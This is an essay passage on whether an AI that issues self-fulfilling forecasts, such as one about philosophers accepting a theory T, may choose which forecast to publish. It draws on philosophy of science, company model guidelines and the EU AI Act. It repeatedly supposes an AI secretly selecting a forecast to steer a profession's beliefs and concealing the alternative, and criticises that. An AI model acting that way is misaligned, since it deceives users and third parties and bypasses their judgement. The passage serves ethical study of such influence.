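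If every announcement influences people, it may seem unfair to call any of them manipulative. Some defenders of nudges argue this way. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the concept of a nudge, a subtle, non-coercive influence meant to help someone make a better decision. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree if they hear about survival. Even a surgeon who gives both figures has to give one first. These defenders argue that since the surgeon can't avoid influencing the patient, choosing the wording deliberately is not manipulative.

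The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and will inevitably bump into other passengers. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. The fact that Jones would have bumped into people anyway obviously doesn't excuse this.

The analogy isn't perfect, because Jones could easily have left his rival on the train, whereas the AI can't leave both consensuses standing. But the AI does have ways to influence people without deceiving them:

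- If it stays silent, philosophers drift to 3.5%, but nobody acquires a false belief about why T lost. This changes somewhat if the AI normally answers such questions, because readers may then take its refusal as a hint.
- If it gives a counterfactual forecast of 30%, publication changes the chance, but the answer is still honest as long as the AI labels it as counterfactual.
- If it reports the even-handed range, from 3.5% to 98.7%, readers who focus on the middle will end up at the high consensus. The AI can warn them that the result depends on how they react. But if it picked this range because of where it would lead them, and didn't tell them, it would be doing what Jones did.

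The defence therefore works against anyone who demands that a forecaster have no influence, but it doesn't excuse concealment, because none of these options requires the forecaster to hide anything.

Ortmann applies a more careful version of the argument to scientific models that already affect what they describe. Scientists can keep using such a model, withhold it or replace it. Each choice affects the outcome, and they usually can't get the consent of everyone concerned. He argues that since they have to do one of these, at least one must be justified. In his main example, which comes from Matthew Kopec, scholars model climate change as a tragedy of the commons, in which each country gains by continuing to emit greenhouse gases whatever the others do. Governments that believe the model may give up on cooperation, which would make the model accurate. Ortmann and Walter Veit argue that if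 this is happening, scholars should switch to more hopeful models, since the evidence doesn't settle which model is right.

The argument shows that scientists may have to choose which forecast to make, but it doesn't justify hiding the choice. Ortmann favours transparent deliberation but doubts that it is always possible. A report's short summary for policymakers, for example, has little room to explain the report's own effects. An AI has less of an excuse, because it can add two sentences to its answer and take follow-up questions. The argument also applies only after a model has begun to influence people, so a company that has never published a forecast about T can still decide not to.

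### Open influence without authority

Suppose a company announces that it wants philosophers to accept T and has instructed its AI to predict that they will. The company deceives nobody, but philosophers can still ask what gives it the right to influence their consensus in this way.

Ortmann separates four wrongs that scientists may commit by steering people with predictions. They may hide what they are doing, take over someone else's role, misrepresent what they are describing, or override people who disagree about which outcome is good. Disclosure can end the hiding and the misrepresentation, but it doesn't stop scientists from taking over someone else's role or overriding people who disagree.

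Teachers of economics may have had this kind of open but unauthorised influence. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018) discusses experiments from 1981 in which people could contribute to a common good or keep their resources. Most groups contributed between 40% and 60% on average, but graduate students of economics contributed only about 20%. They may have learned to act selfishly from theories that assume people are selfish, although selfish people may be more likely to study economics. If the teaching was responsible, the teachers influenced their students openly, but nobody had asked them to change the students' characters.

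Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton concluded from such findings that researchers have a special responsibility for the effects of their theories. They added that when several theories could each make themselves true, researchers have a chance to help create a better world. Their critics Felin and Foss asked on what basis, if not truth, researchers should choose a theory. Trying to create a better world also raises the question of who decides what would be better.

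Philosophers of science argued about this during the COVID-19 pandemic. Philippe van Basshuysen and colleagues suggested in 2021 that leading people to behave more cautiously counted in a pandemic model's favour, even where this made its predictions wrong. But they didn't think modellers should aim for this effect. Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard replied that influencing people is never a legitimate purpose for a model. They argued that reasonable people disagreed about whether the restrictions did more good than harm, and that modellers had no right to settle the matter for them.

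It seems too strong to say that a model should never be used to change the world. Van Basshuysen (2023), in *Austinian model evaluation*, argues that this can sometimes be a model's purpose, as in mechanism design, where economists devise rules, such as those of an auction, to produce a particular result. Ortmann considers this acceptable because the designers work openly and a government has commissioned them. A doctor who warns a patient about an unhealthy lifestyle also hopes to change what happens, but normally has the patient's consent.

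Neither justification carries over easily to the AI. A user who asks about T consents to hearing a forecast, but she can't consent for colleagues who never asked, and the forecast may affect whom their departments hire and what their students believe. Asking everyone is impractical, and the answers might depend on how the AI worded the question.

An authorised rule is meant to fill this gap, but a body can only authorise what it has the power to do itself. A government may commission an auction because it may set the terms of its own sales, and in 2012 the European Central Bank could cite a legal mandate. A philosophers' association might reasonably adopt rules for publishing forecasts about the profession, but it has no authority over what its members believe, so it can't pass any on to a company. Its approval therefore does more to justify a rule that limits the AI's influence, such as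 collecting sealed opinions before publishing anything, than one that tells the AI to promote the truest consensus. If the association approved a rule but kept it secret, the AI would still be deceiving people by following it.

People also need a chance to object before the forecast brings about a consensus, because by 2050 most philosophers will be content with whichever one formed. King and Mertens describe how responsibility for a self-fulfilling prophecy can disappear when one group makes predictions and another acts on them. The forecasters say they were only predicting, and the users say they were only relying on the prediction. An AI company and a foundation that funds research on T could give the same answers. To contest the choice, philosophers would need to see the rejected forecasts and the reasons for rejecting them before the announcement, and someone at the company would have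 to be obliged to reply.

They could also use a condition that Donal Khosrowi proposed for scientific models: modellers should make choices that they would still make if they changed their minds about which outcome is desirable. Here, the test is whether the developer would have adopted the same rule if she had wanted T to lose. Ortmann objects that ignoring foreseeable consequences is itself a value judgement, and one that many people would reject. That objection is strong in a pandemic, when one outcome may involve many more deaths, but much weaker in a dispute about time, where neither consensus does obvious harm.

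Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* that systems whose predictions steer the world create new responsibilities for those who build, deploy and regulate them. They add that AI fairness researchers have so far paid this problem little attention.

### When one forecaster reaches almost everyone

A choice of forecast that would be harmless for an obscure blogger may be illegitimate for a company with a billion users. Van Basshuysen uses the term "performative power" for a prediction's capacity to influence what it describes. This power depends on how many people the prediction reaches, how far they accept it and how much it matters to them. He suggests measuring it by how far the possible predictions would move the outcome from where it would have been without a prediction. If that baseline is 30%, the average shift is 37 percentage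 points on the steep curve and 25 on the gentle one. An AI can therefore have great performative power even where only one forecast would be correct.

Van Basshuysen worries about predictions whose power is out of proportion to their merit. He calls it a monopoly when a single flawed result becomes very influential, and a "tyranny of the majority" when many similar results do so together. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies shrink when public debt exceeds 90% of national income. Governments cited the result to justify spending cuts, and other economists published findings that seemed to confirm it. In 2013 Thomas Herndon and his co-authors found a spreadsheet error and other flaws in the original paper. Even if no AI company dominated the market, the companies' systems could produce the same pattern if they were trained on similar text and all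 gave the same forecast about T.

By this standard, however, an AI that always forecast correctly might never count as a monopoly. Van Basshuysen discusses one measure of merit, whether a prediction matches the outcome after people have reacted to it. On the steep curve, forecasts of 3.5% and 98.7% both match perfectly. The company could decide what a profession believes by choosing between them, and its power would still seem proportionate to its accuracy. He acknowledges that stricter standards may be necessary, since a prediction may turn out right only because it influenced the outcome.

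His remedies include drawing on a wider range of experts and making influence depend on merit rather than social position. He doesn't expect individual scientists to limit their own influence, and divides that task among universities, journals, the press and political institutions. A dominant AI company has more control over its reach than a scientist does, so it can reasonably be asked to do more. It could show rival forecasts next to its own. If the forecasts disagreed, readers would probably react less strongly to any one of them, and the AI might no longer be able to choose between two consensuses.

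### What company and legal rules cover

The rules that companies have written for their own models cover the secret choice fairly well. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Claude should not lie or deliberately create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. It should also avoid influencing people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. Anthropic adds as a rule of thumb that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. An AI that knowingly announced 98.7% and concealed the alternative would break these rules. One that chose openly would probably satisfy the rules on honesty, but those rules don't settle whether it had the right to choose.

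OpenAI's guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, have a similar effect. The 2025 versions forbid a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda and, by default, to mislead them by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. The fact that the opposite forecast would also have come true is surely such information. It is less clear whether the rule on agendas covers an AI that favours 98.7% because of a quirk in its scoring, since the preference may be unintended and the model may have no information about it.

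Both documents leave enforcement largely to the company that wrote them. They also focus on how a model treats the people it talks to, whereas a forecast about T affects many philosophers who never used the model.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its ban on manipulation is narrower. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique is intended to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

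A secret choice might count as a deceptive technique under Article 5 even though the forecast is true. But the ban probably doesn't apply to a forecast that people will accept a theory about time, because accepting a theory is hardly a decision in the ordinary sense and significant harm would be difficult to show. It could well apply to a secretly selected forecast that a sound bank will fail, because depositors would decide to withdraw their money and some could lose their savings. The ban probably wouldn't cover an open choice in either case, since the AI would have deceived nobody. Article 5 doesn't require a company to have a mandate before it selects a self-fulfilling forecast.
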